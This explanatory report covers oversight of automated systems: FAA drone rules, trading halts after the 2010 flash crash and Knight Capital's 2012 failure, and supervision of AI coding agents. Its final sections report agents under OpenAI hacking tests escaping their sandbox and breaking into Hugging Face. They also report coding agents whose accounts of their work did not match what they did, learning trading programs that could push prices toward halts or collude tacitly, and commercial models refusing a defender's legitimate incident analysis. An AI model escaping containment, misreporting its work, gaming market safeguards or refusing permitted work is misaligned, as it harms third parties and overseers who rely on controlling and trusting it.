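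Some fleets might have no coordinator. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the proposal as requiring coordinators only "as needed", although the FAA's fact sheet lists both a supervisor and a coordinator as required for companies with a certificate. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* describes cases in which one supervisor could oversee a whole fleet, for instance where the system has passed a validation check. The flights would be routine and scheduled, such as inspections of electrical substations. Autonomy Global also reports that some experts find the proposal's distinctions inconsistent. A supervisor working without coordinators could ground the fleet but might not notice one drone in trouble.

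Coordinators would need five hours of supervised experience with the drone model they oversee, and five more hours every 12 months to stay current. About 60% of the time, one drone from the example above would go five hours without requesting help, so new coordinators could qualify without ever handling a problem. The requirement would be more useful if it included simulated emergencies.

The proposal also limits working time to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, and requires ten consecutive hours of rest in every 24. These rules address fatigue, but not the loss of attention during uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge described.

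### Why the FAA restricts manual control

The FAA sees no need for a pilot's certificate, mainly because automation has reduced the pilot's role in drones. A pilot on board is responsible for the safety of a flight, but the drone industry has come to rely on technology "rather than human interaction or intervention" for safe flight, the FAA writes in the proposal's preamble, quoted by the drone news site DroneXL (2025).

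This argument about licences also bears on manual flying. If coordinators could take over the controls, the FAA would need some assurance that they could fly. A drone far from its operator can lose its link at any moment, so it must be able to fly safely alone anyway. Bainbridge's argument about fading skills also supports the FAA's position, since a coordinator who took the controls only in emergencies would be badly out of practice.

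Drone companies objected that people fly many of these missions by hand today. Aloft, a drone software company, told the FAA that most flights beyond visual range combine automation with human control, and that operators had proved this safe under thousands of waivers. The waivers show that the FAA has often accepted manual control, but judging its safety would require accident rates.

Aloft's argument is most convincing for flights whose purpose changes on the way. A delivery drone can follow a planned route, but a police crew searching for a missing person may want to look behind a particular building, and it is hard to turn every such decision into a high-level command. Existing operators also worried about their investments. According to DLA Piper, industry associations wanted an easier route into Part 108 for companies with a good safety record under waivers.

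A counter-proposal published in September (DroneXL, 2025) would keep Part 108 largely as it is and add a category for low-risk flights with a certificated remote pilot. The pilot could fly by hand or use simple programmed routes. This would be a reasonable compromise, because anyone allowed to steer would have passed a test. The FAA would have to run two systems, but it would do that anyway, since Part 107 would continue to cover flights within sight.

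### From the licensed pilot to the company

The trade publication Commercial UAV News describes the change as a shift from individual certification to organisational accountability. The company would decide whether its supervisors and coordinators were qualified. The Transportation Security Administration would still check their backgrounds, possibly including fingerprints and criminal records, but not their ability to handle a drone in trouble.

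The FAA would learn about performance mainly from the companies. They would have to report their flight hours every month, and also report events such as loss of control, unplanned landings and failures of data services. California's Department of Motor Vehicles similarly depends on driverless taxi operators to report their own failures.

Certifying companies has a precedent. After Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, the FAA began to certify each airline individually, according to the FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025). But airline pilots still need licences, so the precedent supports adding oversight of companies but offers little evidence on whether to stop testing individuals.

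The case for the change is that the company controls most of what matters: which drones it buys, how many each coordinator watches, and when it cancels flights. A licensed pilot responsible for a flight has little influence over these decisions, just as the safety driver in Tempe had no influence over Uber's staffing.

Yet the proposal still makes an individual, the operations supervisor, "directly responsible for" the safe operation of all the company's drones, and the final authority over it. Supervisors who can refuse to fly when there are too few coordinators would have authority to match that responsibility. If managers can overrule them, supervisors could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for other people's decisions about staffing and software. Before granting a certificate, the FAA could reduce this risk by checking that the supervisor can ground the fleet without anyone's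 permission.

### Keeping drones apart without a controller

No air traffic controller would direct these drones. The FAA would set the traffic rules and approve the services that apply them. Companies would keep their drones apart in three stages.

Before a flight, the operator shares its operational intent, which describes the blocks of airspace the drone will use and when. Software checks this plan for overlaps with other operators' plans. During the flight, conformance monitoring checks whether each drone is keeping to its plan. If a drone still comes too close to another aircraft, its detect-and-avoid system steers it away.

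Automated data service providers would supply much of this. Under Part 146 the FAA would approve and supervise them, and their services would have to meet industry standards. A drone company could also act as its own provider.

The example below compares how this system and a controller would each handle two aircraft due to cross the same point at about 10:03.

| Step | Two airliners with a controller | Two drones from different companies |
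|---|---|---|
| Planning | Both crews file flight plans, which do not guarantee a safe distance at the crossing. | Company A files a block of airspace for 10:00–10:04. Company B plans to use the same block from 10:02 to 10:06. |
| Noticing the conflict | The controller sees on radar that the aircraft will pass too close. | B's data service finds that the plans overlap for two minutes. |
| Choosing a solution | The controller decides which aircraft should climb, turn or slow down. | B's software delays take-off by two minutes. |
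| Carrying it out | The controller radios an instruction. The pilot repeats it and complies. | B files a new plan for 10:04–10:08. Nobody gives either drone an order. |
| Checking | The controller watches both aircraft and gives further instructions if necessary. | Software compares each drone's position with its plan. If wind holds A's drone back past 10:04, B's drone changes its path. |
| Last resort | Equipment on board tells the pilots to climb or descend. | Detect-and-avoid systems steer the drones apart. |

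The controller knows about both aircraft and has authority over both, so can easily account for something unusual, such as a sick passenger on one of them. In the drone example, each coordinator may see only one company's aircraft, and neither can command the other's. If A's drone is carrying blood to a hospital, B's drone will give way only if the plan or the rules account for that.

Software has the advantage over human controllers when there are many aircraft. Ten aircraft form 45 pairs that could conflict, and 100 form 4,950. A controller handles heavy traffic partly by using standard routes and dividing the airspace with other controllers. Software can compare all the pairs directly, as long as every provider shares its plans with the others.

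Companies may also be tempted to reserve more airspace than they need, because the FAA would track how well they keep to their plans and a drone is less likely to stray outside a large block. But doubling a block's length, width, height and duration takes up 16 times as much airspace, measured as volume multiplied by time. If every company did this, each would gain a little reliability, but all of them would find fewer free routes. This is another example of the price of anarchy. The FAA could counter it by limiting the size of blocks or charging for them.

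The three stages also don't apply everywhere. Operators would have to compare plans in advance only where at least 25 people are together within a mile. Over emptier land, drones could rely on detect-and-avoid systems and right-of-way rules.

### Workload and awareness in automated traffic

Experiments with air traffic controllers suggest that people would find it difficult to watch automated drone traffic as a fallback and step in when something goes wrong. In a simulation that Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman published in 2001, experienced controllers were worse at detecting conflicts in heavy traffic when they only monitored aircraft than when they directed them. The aircraft in that study had pilots, and drone traffic could be much denser.

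The data service itself may also fail, which would make a coordinator's task even harder. Without the service, coordinators might not know where other companies' drones are, so a command that moves one drone out of danger could send it towards another drone. They would need a simple response prepared in advance, such as landing every drone at the nearest safe site in a fixed order.

Jonas Lundberg and Björn Johansson's Joint Control Framework is a method for finding such weak points before an accident. An analyst draws a timeline and marks each moment when a person or a machine perceives something, makes a decision or acts. The analyst places each mark on one of six levels, which from lowest to highest are physical movement, concrete actions, general plans, trade-offs between values, intended effects and the overall understanding of the situation.

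In the airliner example, the controller works on most of these levels within a minute or two, understanding the situation, weighing delay against safety, choosing a plan and turning it into an instruction. In the drone example, software handles the plan and the movements. Engineers settled the trade-off between delay and safety months earlier, when they programmed how the software resolves overlaps. B's coordinator may become involved only after the drone has changed course.

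A chart like this gives more detail than a single number on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which would put both the delayed take-off and the change of course near the top. A coordinator has time to question the delay because the drone is still on the ground, but the change of course happens in the air and may need an immediate decision about whether the drone can still reach its destination. A display for coordinators should therefore explain changes of course first, including what the drone is avoiding, whether it will return to its route, and how much battery it has left.

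### Who gives way to whom

The most disputed part of the proposal is when drones must give way to crewed aircraft. Currently, they must always do so. Under Part 108, a drone would have to give way to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position, using either ADS-B Out, the usual equipment, or an approved electronic conspicuity device. Whether or not the aircraft broadcasts, the drone would also have to give way if the aircraft is arriving at or leaving an airport or heliport, or if the encounter is in the busier controlled airspace around large airports or over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, a crewed aircraft that did not broadcast would have to give way to the drone.

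A pilot has to see the drone to give way to it. If a small aeroplane flies at 100 knots towards a drone approaching at 25 metres per second, and the pilot needs 12 seconds to notice the drone, recognise it and turn, the pilot would have to spot it about 900 metres away. At that distance, a drone 1.5 metres across looks about as large as a pea five metres away. Part 108 drones would carry lights, which would help, but the pilot may also be watching for power lines and trees.

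Agricultural pilots have particular reason to object because they work close to the ground and often far from towns. Their association, the NAAA, wrote in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". According to Flying's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal*, groups representing private and airline pilots also opposed the change and considered the drones' detect-and-avoid capabilities insufficient.

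The FAA's approach has some logic, because a drone can receive a broadcast from far away and react within moments, whereas detecting an aeroplane that isn't broadcasting requires cameras, radar or microphones. Pilots could regain priority by fitting a broadcasting device. AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* reports that the agency also considered requiring ADS-B Out for all flights below 500 feet, which would have been simpler but left pilots no choice.

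This approach can fail if a pilot's transmitter stops working without the pilot knowing. The pilot would still expect the drone to give way, but the drone would receive no signal and keep going. Similarly, an unnoticed transponder fault contributed to the loss of the British Tornado in 2003.

Transport unions asked for fixed distances between drones and other aircraft around commercial airports and in controlled airspace. TTD, a federation of these unions, backed the airline pilots' recommendation of 1,000 feet vertically and one mile horizontally. Since the drones would fly no higher than 400 feet, any aircraft below 1,000 feet would have to be at least a mile from every drone. An airliner on a normal approach is that low for about its last three nautical miles, so the rule would close a wide strip at the end of each runway to drones. That seems a modest loss near major airports, but applying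 the rule to low-flying helicopters across a whole city could stop most deliveries.

More than half of the roughly 3,100 substantive comments on the proposal concerned right of way, according to DroneXL (2026). The FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026 to ask about right of way and electronic conspicuity. Ryan reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

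The proposal would require drones to detect and avoid aircraft that do not broadcast their position, but only over the most densely populated areas. If the FAA extended this requirement to farmland, drones there could also avoid an aircraft whose transmitter had failed. This would make rural drones more expensive, and farms and pipeline companies would pay much of the added cost. The FAA could limit that cost by requiring the better sensors only where crop-dusters and helicopters regularly fly low.

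## Trading halts and limits on automated trading

Stock exchanges have regulated fast automated systems with many owners for much longer than aviation officials have. Competing firms run programs that buy, sell or withdraw within milliseconds. An exchange cannot make those choices for them, but it can reject an order, limit the prices at which shares trade, or stop trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, can also set rules for the firms that connect programs to the exchanges. Much of the present American system was developed after two failures, one across the market in 2010 and one inside a single firm in 2012.

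### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within half an hour. A joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, begins with a fund company that wanted protection against a fall in the shares it held. At 2:32 p.m. the company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies.

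The program sold contracts at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This works only if high volume means many willing buyers. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold very little, bought some of the contracts and resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 net.

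If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 900 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000 a minute, the program sells 4,500, even though no new buyers have appeared. The fund company's program finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

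The fall spread to individual shares. Many firms had set their systems to pause after sharp price moves so that staff could check whether the data were right. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers. Some sell orders were then matched with stub quotes, placeholder prices that firms had entered only because they had to quote something. According to *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, by the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, these could be as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those before the plunge.

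*The Flash Crash*, a study based on the futures exchange's records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded as they had on the three previous days. Slides for the study cite a survey in which most financial advisers blamed computers and high-frequency trading. High-frequency traders can still do harm, because a strategy that works in a calm market can speed up a fall in a thin one.

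The joint report's emphasis on one seller is also disputed. The futures exchange objected that the seller's program accounted for only a small part of the day's trading. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The joint report had not mentioned Sarao, who pleaded guilty in 2016. It remains uncertain how much his spoofing contributed to the crash.

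### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. They do this when stop orders could trigger one another. A stop order becomes an order to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, so one sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. *The Flash Crash* explains that the E-mini pause began if such a chain would move the price by more than six index points. With the contract near 1,060, that was about 0.6%.

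During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, even though the fund company's program kept selling for several more minutes.

Nobody could have analysed the market in five seconds. The exchange's staff had made the important decision earlier, when they chose the trigger and the length of the pause. The computers then paused trading once and left the traders to respond, unlike the volunteers in the toll experiments who kept changing tolls before the cars had adjusted.

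The pause probably caused the recovery, given the timing, but a single case cannot prove it because prices may already have fallen far enough to attract buyers. The pause covered only the futures, and many individual shares traded at their most extreme prices after it had ended.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

A firm can have full command of its own trading system and still fail to stop it. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges.

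The program still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace the function, but reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

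When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers correctly handled orders with that setting. The eighth started Power Peg, which no longer registered that an order was complete and so kept sending more orders. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had mistakenly sold $3.15 billion of others.

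From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails warning of the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen did not show that limit, issued no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also combined positions from several sources, so staff could not tell where the large positions came from. They reached only the first of Endsley's levels, perceiving the problem without understanding it.

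Knight's technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly. This made it worse, because more incoming orders then activated the old function on those servers too. Disconnecting the program from the market would have stopped the problem even without a correct diagnosis, but Knight had given the technicians no clear guidance on when to do that.

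The errors also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading volume and the price moved by over 10%. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC had brought under its market access rule (SEC, 2013). The trading loss was 38 times as large, so Knight already had a strong financial reason to avoid such an error, but it lacked a way to recognise and stop one.

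### Market-wide halts and price bands

Market-wide halts existed before 2010, but the rules then in force did not stop the flash crash. The first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and reaching it after 2:30 p.m. would not have triggered a halt. Since 2013 the thresholds have depended on how far the S&P 500 falls below the previous day's close:

| Fall | Example: previous close of 5,000 | Effect |
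|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4,650 | 15-minute halt, unless it happens at or after 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 4,350 | Another 15-minute halt, with the same exception |
| 20% | 4,000 | Trading ends for the day |

The index was down about 8.6% at its lowest on 6 May 2010, so the current rule would have stopped trading in all shares for 15 minutes.

These halts do not help when a single share collapses in a steady market. In May 2010, while it was still investigating the crash, the SEC told Congress that it was working with the exchanges on pauses for individual shares. The exchanges introduced the pauses that year and later replaced them with price bands, known as limit up-limit down. SIFMA gives the usual widths as 5%, 10% or 20% above and below a share's average price over the previous five minutes, with separate limits for very cheap shares.

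Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $40 and the band is 5%, so nobody can trade them below $38 or above $42. A faulty program sends an order to sell 50,000 shares at any price. Buyers want 10,000 shares at $39.50 and 15,000 at $38.40, and the next highest bid is $31.

- Without the band, the program sells 25,000 shares to the first two groups and the other 25,000 at $31.
- With the band, it sells the first 25,000, and the rest stay on offer at $38. If buyers take them within 15 seconds, trading continues. If not, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and then reopens it with an auction.

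If new buyers appear at $38, the band saves the seller $7 a share, or $175,000. The faulty program can keep sending orders, but it cannot trade at $31.

The band moves with the average, so it does not stop a slower decline. If the same share falls steadily by 40 cents a minute, it costs $32 after 20 minutes, a fall of 20%. Its average price over the last five minutes is then about $33, which puts the lower limit at about $31.35, and the price never reaches the limit. The band is designed this way because shares sometimes lose a fifth of their value for good reasons, and a fixed limit would keep people from selling at a realistic price.

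The SEC also banned stub quotes in November 2010. Firms that must quote prices continuously now have to keep their quotes within a reasonable range of the market price. The ban and the bands together make a repeat of the one-cent trades unlikely.

### Checks inside the trading firm

A price band applies only once an order has reached the exchange. Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders first. The checks must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like duplicates or have a price or size that looks wrong. The rule also covers customers who trade through a broker's connection to an exchange, so the broker has to control programs it may not have written. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

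The rule was already in force when Knight's program failed. Knight's staff had concluded that the firm's controls met the rule, but they had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that these worked. They had not considered what would happen if the order-sending program itself malfunctioned. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting mistake that nobody noticed.

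A firm-wide limit connected to the program would have greatly reduced Knight's loss. The firm built up $6.65 billion in unwanted positions in 45 minutes, an average of about $148 million a minute. At that rate, an automatic limit of $100 million would have stopped the program after about 40 seconds. If the loss had grown in proportion to the positions, it would have been about $7 million by then.

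Such a limit can also stop a firm from placing trades that would reduce its risk, and if many firms reach their limits during a crash, the market loses buyers when sellers need them. The firms' own pauses had this effect in 2010. A better design would block trades that increase a position and still allow those that reduce it, but this requires accurate data on the firm's position, and Knight's monitoring screen was giving inaccurate figures that morning.

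European rules are more specific about emergencies. Under the technical standards for the EU's MiFID II directive, which have applied since 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. Firms must also monitor their trading as it happens, with automatic alerts within five seconds of a problem. Trading venues must be able to cancel a member's orders themselves, for example when the member is technically unable to do so.

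The kill functionality is an override that the regulator requires but the firm operates. This division is sensible because the firm knows what its program is meant to do and the regulator does not. However, cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, and the firm must also stop its program from sending new orders. At Knight, a kill switch would have helped only if somebody had been willing to use it before finding the cause. Firms therefore need to decide in advance who may use the switch and how large a loss justifies it, and to make clear that nobody will be punished for a false alarm.

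### The audit trail

Regulators could not quickly work out what had happened in the 2010 crash. They had preliminary findings on 18 May and the full report on 30 September, almost five months after it, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said dozens of specialists had taken four months to collect and process the data for a few hours of trading, as reported in ThinkAdvisor's *SEC approves national market system to better track trades* (2012). They examined trades totalling more than 19 billion shares, and the best prices for over 7,800 securities on each exchange in every millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*.

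The investigators had to deal with the quantity of records and also merge them, because each exchange kept its own in its own form. In July 2012 the SEC (2012) ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build a Consolidated Audit Trail. It would record every order, change, cancellation and trade in US-listed shares and share options, and identify the brokers that handled them.

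The consolidated audit trail lets regulators find the cause of a crash afterwards, decide whether someone broke the law and adjust the limits for next time. They do not use it to intervene during the crash. The SEC first proposed real-time reporting, but under the final rule the exchanges cannot demand the data before 8 a.m. on the next trading day, as WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Consolidated Audit Trail Rule* explains. Halts and price bands have to work without anyone knowing the cause of the crash.

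The system was not finished until July 2024, 14 years after the crash. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) reports that the exchanges' initial budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million, more than four times the SEC's 2016 estimate of the annual cost, partly because trading was much heavier than expected. The SEC has let the exchanges remove personal details such as names and addresses, so regulators who want to identify an investor still have to use older systems.

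On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to run the Consolidated Audit Trail itself, with funding from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data, and the change would save more than $100 million a year, according to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026). The American Securities Association, an industry group, welcomed the proposal and had long objected that the database exposed investors to surveillance and hackers. Better Markets (2026), which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, had urged the SEC in June not to dismantle the system any further, citing the months it took to reconstruct the flash crash.

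Both concerns are reasonable, and they conflict less than they seem to. To reconstruct a crash, investigators mainly need to know which orders came from the same account and in what sequence they arrived. They can ask for a name later. Direct control would also make the SEC clearly responsible for the costs, although a future Congress could cut the budget.

Reconstructing events depends more on accurate clocks than on names. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the proposal would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. If one firm's clock is 50 milliseconds fast and another's is 50 milliseconds slow, events up to a tenth of a second apart can appear in the wrong order. Knight alone made about 150 trades in an average tenth of a second on 1 August 2012. This precision is enough to show which firm went wrong, but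 not always which program reacted to which.

### Whether halts calm markets

A halt is meant to give people time to check their information and buyers time to appear, but traders who expect one may rush to sell before it begins. This is called the magnet effect, because the price seems to be drawn towards the limit. In a 1994 theoretical paper, Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed how the prospect of a halt can make traders place their orders earlier and so increase volatility.

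In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes if a leading share index fell 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. The index reached both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening. The authorities suspended the system that evening, after four trading days.

With only two percentage points between the halt and the closure, anyone who still held shares when trading resumed had good reason to sell at once. The American thresholds of 7% and 13% are six points apart. But Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, so some of the selling would have happened without the rule.

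The United States had a comparable test in March 2020, when fear of the pandemic triggered the 7% halt on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. The index did not fall by 13% on any of these days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended and found no significant magnet effect. The group included the exchanges that run the halts, which is a reason for some caution. Three of the four halts also came within about six minutes of the opening, leaving little time for a rush to develop. The halt on 16 March did not end the fall, and the index closed 12% down.

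Halts in single shares have a more mixed record. Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin (1994) compared trading halts on the New York Stock Exchange with similar price moves without a halt. On the first full trading day after a halt, volume was 230% higher than after the comparable moves, and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. But officials may have stopped trading because the news was unusually important, and such news would have produced heavy trading anyway. The halts in the study also depended on officials' judgement, while today's price bands act automatically.

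The bands faced a severe test on 24 August 2015, when share prices fell sharply at the opening and the system paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund holds a collection of shares, and specialist traders normally keep its price close to the value of those shares. They could not do so reliably while some of the shares were not trading. Several large funds fell much further than their holdings, and some resumed trading, reached a band and stopped again. The exchanges later changed how they reopen a share after a pause, allowing more time and a wider range of prices when buyers and sellers are far apart.

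These cases support using halts when buyers are temporarily scarce or a program is faulty, as with the E-mini in 2010. Halts help much less when bad news justifies a lower price. Their design also matters a great deal, because thresholds need to be far apart and a pause in one product can make a related one harder to price.

### Trading systems that learn

Most of these rules assume that a program will keep behaving as it did when the firm tested it. The European standards require firms to test an algorithm before first using it and before any substantial update. A program that learns from each day's trading can change its behaviour without anyone installing an update, so the firm and its regulator have to decide how much change requires a new test.

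In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the British financial system, warned that such programs might learn that they profit from periods of market stress and act to make them more likely. For example, without anyone intending it, a program might learn that prices usually rebound after a halt meant to calm the market, and push a share's price down towards its band so that it can buy cheaply.

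Learning programs might also cooperate at other investors' expense. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated traders that used reinforcement learning. Without communicating, the programs learned to trade less aggressively against one another and earned more than they would have under competition. Price bands would not catch this, because prices need not jump. The audit trail could reveal the pattern, but it doesn't record why the programs traded as they did, and laws against collusion usually require an agreement.

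In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises British financial firms, to run stress tests of AI-driven market shocks. A useful test would let several firms' learning programs trade against one another in a simulated market with the real halt rules, and check whether they start selling earlier as the market nears the threshold for a halt. The firms would have to repeat the test regularly, since a program that passes may later learn to behave differently.

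## AI agents that act on other people's systems

A trading program can act only in the markets its owner has connected it to, but a general-purpose AI agent can browse websites, write and run software, and send messages, often on systems whose owners never agreed to deal with it. A site owner who wants an agent to stop is in much the same position as the patrol officers on Interstate 280, who could block the taxi's way but could not give it an order.

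### What an AI agent is and who can stop it

In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". A process is a running program whose steps a programmer wrote in advance. An agent works out its own steps from the goal, what it observes and what it remembers. By this standard, most automated trading systems are not agents, because they carry out strategies that analysts defined.

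Suppose a user asks an agent to book a cheap train to Chicago for Friday. The agent's language model chooses an action, such as opening a ticket site, and the software around the model carries it out and returns the result. The model then chooses the next action. The user has not said which sites to visit or what to do if the cheap tickets are sold out. Four parties have some power over what happens next.

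| Party | What it can do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Set limits beforehand, stop the task, withdraw access to accounts | May not be watching, and may be unable to reverse a purchase |
| The company that runs the agent | Stop one agent or all of them, change their software | Has to notice that something is wrong |
| The owner of the ticket site | Block the connection, cancel a login, limit the number of requests | Cannot stop the agent elsewhere, and may not know whose it is |
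| The state | Set rules, fine or sue the company, ask a court for an order | Usually acts weeks or months later |

The user and the company are supervisors, while the site's owner and the state are regulators. People who download a model and run it on their own computers are both user and operator, and no company can switch the agent off for them.

### How developers supervise coding agents

Programmers were among the first to use agents heavily at work, and they have full authority over the agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised coding agents, and found that much of the supervision happens before the agent starts.

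Some developers first set limits by listing things the agent must never delete, keeping a file of standing instructions, or confining the agent to a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do little damage. Others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control in any case, including one whose agent another team had set up.

Next, the developers asked the agent for a draft plan, corrected it, and divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately. One developer had learned not to leave everything to the agent after it made an important technical decision in one part of a project and contradicted it hours later. But developers often could not tell in advance how much detail an agent needed, and writing instructions sometimes took so much effort that it cancelled out the benefit.

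The users rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never chose to read its reasoning. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent halfway through was also unreliable. One developer found that new instructions did not get the agent back on track and had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

Most of the checking came afterwards, and its thoroughness depended on what was at stake. A developer working on part of a larger system read and approved every line. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Many used shortcuts:

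- They read the agent's plan and assumed it had followed it.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries and lists of changes.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One had released a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier.

Tests are the most defensible of these shortcuts, provided a person decides what they check. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. A plan is weaker evidence because it describes what the agent intended, and Dhanorkar and colleagues found that agents' accounts of their work did not always match what they had done. One developer gave the same request to two agents and took their agreement as reassurance, but agreement is useful evidence only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

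### Effects on workload and awareness

When developers delegate coding to an agent, they read code instead of writing it, which can take longer. Suppose an agent produces 600 lines in ten minutes and the developer needs two hours to check them properly. In the fan-out formula, ten minutes is the neglect time and 120 minutes the interaction time, so fan-out is 10 / 120 + 1, or about 1.1, and one agent keeps the developer busy almost all the time. If the developer only reads the test results, which takes five minutes, fan-out rises to 10 / 5 + 1 = 3, so the developer can run several agents at once only by skipping the full check.

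Corrections add to the work of review because an agent that fixes one fault may change other parts of the code. Developers felt they had to review everything again after each attempt.

They also lost awareness of their own projects, which shows that the out-of-the-loop problem occurs in programming too. One described their understanding of the agent's code as "very surface level" and spent a long time changing a font size because they had not written the code.

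The interviews show what developers do but not how many errors they miss, and nobody measured their workload. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, so leaving the agents unwatched was less risky. An agent that works alone for days could do far more damage before anyone reviews the result.

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) expect similar problems in military headquarters. They argue that agents weaken the operator's understanding of the system, leave less time to intervene and make supervision more work, so having an operator present does not prove that there is oversight. Their warning is based on reasoning rather than measurement, because they reviewed 240 testing practices but did not assess how to test supervision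 itself.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could not command them. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
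|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test. They advise that there is no need to stop it. |
| 5–7 July | | After another alert, OpenAI takes an affected internal server offline. It resumes testing on 7 July. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into its systems. | OpenAI does not notice. |
| By 16 July | It detects the break-in, closes off access, tells the police and publishes an account. | |
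| 17 July | | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected its data. |
| 19 July | | An alert reveals suspicious activity on OpenAI's own systems. It stops the tests soon afterwards. |
| 20 July | It confirms that it had already replaced two of the stolen credentials OpenAI has found. | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible. |
| 21 July | | OpenAI says so publicly. |

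Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the break-in, which it found with the help of AI that sorts through security signals. But the agents had spread through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This suggests that its first response was slower than it wanted.

Hugging Face could act only on its own systems. It repaired the weakness, cancelled credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. When it published its account, it did not know which model the agents used or whom to contact. By contrast, the police in San Bruno, who could not ticket a driverless taxi, knew which company to contact.

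Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then ran a downloadable model on its own machines and finished the analysis within hours instead of the usual days.

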